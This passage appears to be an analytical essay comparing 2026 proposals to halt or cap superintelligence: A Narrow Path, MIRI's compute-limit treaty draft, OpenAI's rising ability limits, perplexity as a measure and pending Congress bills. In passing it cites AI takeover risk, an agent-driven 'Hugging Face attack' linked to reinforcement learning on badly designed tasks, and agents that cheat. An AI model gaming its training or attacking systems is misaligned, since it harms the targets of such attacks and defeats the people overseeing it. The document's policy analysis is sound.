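The rule against AIs improving AIs has attracted the most criticism. It covers systems that developers find through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand, which includes nearly every language model. Miotti would forbid GPT-4 from giving considerable help in developing GPT-5, but would let an AI transcribe a meeting about GPT-5. According to the critique, any line between major and minor help will be either too strict to put into practice or too weak to matter, and companies will fight it.

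By 2026 the line had become easier to draw. The difficult cases in 2024 involved coding assistants that finished a programmer's function, but OpenAI's agents now put in more hours of research work than its staff do, which is major help by any reasonable definition. Enforcing the rule would also be much more disruptive now, because it would stop much of the company's research rather than just annoy programmers.

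### What counts as superintelligence?

Leahy told Modern CTO that ControlAI takes its definition of superintelligence from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. He paraphrased the definition as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admitted it was broad but said it had to be, because the technology is so dangerous and nobody knows where the line is.

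A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence differently. The AI must be able to work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could get around human control. AI that someone could easily modify to meet all these conditions also counts.

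Under Leahy's version, an AI could count as a superintelligence just because it was good at hacking. He said in the same interview that the director of the NSA had described Mythos as able to break into most of the agency's classified systems within hours. A prosecutor could argue that such a model already threatens the government, but Leahy doesn't call Mythos a superintelligence. The bill's version would exclude a system that was good only at hacking, but it could include one that merely matched people at most tasks, far short of the vastly superhuman system Leahy usually has in mind.

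Leahy was right that the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. It would also make developers disclose information about their systems before deployment, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A law that could send people to prison would need a more precise definition of what it covers than one that sets out what officials should study.

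That is a serious problem for Leahy, who wants to criminalize even a failed attempt. A developer might not know whether its next model would exceed the limit until after training. His proposal to regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence, especially AI that builds AI, is a better answer. Inspectors can see whether a company is using AI agents to build its next model, even if nobody can say how intelligent that model will be.

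### Trust, but verify

Leahy wants the United States and China to check that neither is building a superintelligence. He calls this "trust but verify", a slogan Ronald Reagan used in arms talks with the Soviet Union. Under the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, each country stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for years.

A dangerous computer program is harder to recognize than a missile, so most plans focus on chips. Miotti compares them to uranium. Training a leading model takes large, expensive data centres, and only a few companies can make the necessary hardware. He proposes an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, to monitor computing power and check that countries enforce the rules.

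MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025 that relies much more heavily on limiting computing power. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Countries would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit. Training GPT-4 in 2022 probably took around 20 times that limit, so the draft would prohibit new models trained with far less computation than those people already use, though people could keep using existing ones.

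A limit on computation avoids the argument over what counts as superintelligence, because inspectors only have to measure computation. It also bans many harmless models. MIRI's researchers accept this because they consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of an AI takeover. They add that people who don't share their fear of a takeover might still support a halt to prevent misuse or mass unemployment.

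A country could still cheat. Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme that international inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though they regularly visited its declared sites. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Inspections don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a secret project needs three years, and inspectors and spies have a 30% chance of finding it each year. It has a 34% chance of finishing undetected. If a chip shortage stretches the project to ten years, that chance falls to about 3%.

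Leahy's view that a superintelligence would destroy its builder should also discourage cheating, but only if governments believe it. A government that expects to keep control has more reason to cheat when its rivals obey the rules, because it could then gain a decisive lead.

The United States and China are still a long way from agreeing to inspections. In September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

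### Limits that rise over time

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more flexible limit. AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

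Leahy's comparison with driving in fog allows for this, since he says the driver should stop or crawl. Whether the companies would move that slowly depends on who judges the safeguards and how often they find them inadequate.

The companies would also need to measure ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time.

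Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

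This last objection is especially worrying because reinforcement learning on badly designed tasks seems to have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. A limit on perplexity could encourage the training most likely to produce agents that cheat. Language models have also predicted text better than people for years, so perplexity can't show when they overtake people at anything else.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How people would check | When they could go further |
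|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, and AI that breaks any of four conditions | National rules and an international agency that monitors computing power | After at least 20 years, with a mature science of intelligence |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Tracking chips and inspecting how people use them | When development no longer carries catastrophic risks |
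| Altman and Brockman | Models beyond the latest agreed level of ability | A shared measure, possibly perplexity | Whenever a company shows adequate safeguards |

### Bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

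Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to dealing with that problem. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways and harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Leahy thinks fast recursive self-improvement could begin by then.

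Joel Beasley, who hosts Modern CTO, told Leahy that a ban would need a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Leahy replied that disasters change laws only if campaigners have already done nearly all the work, as civil rights groups had before Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat. The Hugging Face break-in came less than two weeks later. Almost five months after the break-in, Congress had drafts ready but had passed no new law, which is consistent with both men's views.

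### What would waiting cost?

A ban could delay cures as well as dangers. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world total. A 20-year delay would then lead to 200 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 2.4 percentage points, even if we ignore future generations.

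Leahy clearly thinks the risk is much higher than that. But a delay reduces that risk only if people use the time to learn how to control AI, and if the ban holds. If a country broke the ban in year 15, people would have lost most of the benefits and might still face much of the danger.

Miotti points out that people would still have other kinds of AI, and expects these to transform work and education within the 20 years. A bounded laboratory assistant might find many of the same drugs, so 10 million lives a year looks like a high estimate of the loss. MIRI's draft would probably lead to a greater loss than *A Narrow Path*, because its limit on computation would also stop large models built for medicine.

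### Ideas are harder to inspect than chips

Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. If they halve the computation needed to train a given model every year, one that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 after seven years and fall within MIRI's limit. After 20 years, it would take about a millionth of today's computation.

MIRI's draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Algorithms might also improve more slowly without large experiments. But inspectors can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than they can detect that a mathematician with a laptop has found a better algorithm. The mathematician could also get help from AI models that remain legal, including ones people have already downloaded.

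Miotti concedes that safety has to be traded against other things people value, but he denies that a ban would be totalitarian. He points out that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and says most people are glad of it. He argues that acting early would protect privacy, because once dangerous AI can run in any house, governments can control it only by watching every house. This is a good argument for restricting large data centres now, but it is less reassuring about year 15 of the ban, which might by then cover work that anyone could do at home.

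### Containing the developers

A ban is also a form of containment, applied to companies and governments. Inspectors have to find every important route to a superintelligence and notice a violation before the project succeeds. Companies could also persuade the people enforcing the ban to give way, since they can lobby legislators and promise them growth or military power.

Limits on what is built have a major advantage over containment, since inspectors would have to outwit other people rather than something far more intelligent than themselves. Developers need chips, electricity and staff, any of whom might reveal the work, and most developers want to avoid prison. This advantage could shrink if developers used advanced AI to hide their work, although inspectors could use AI too.

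Enforcement is much harder against a country than against a company. A court can fine OpenAI or order it to stop a training run, but it has no such power over a nuclear-armed government. Other countries could cut off that government's supply of chips, which would work slowly, or sabotage its data centres, which could start a war. They would have to make that choice before anyone could prove that the project was close to succeeding.
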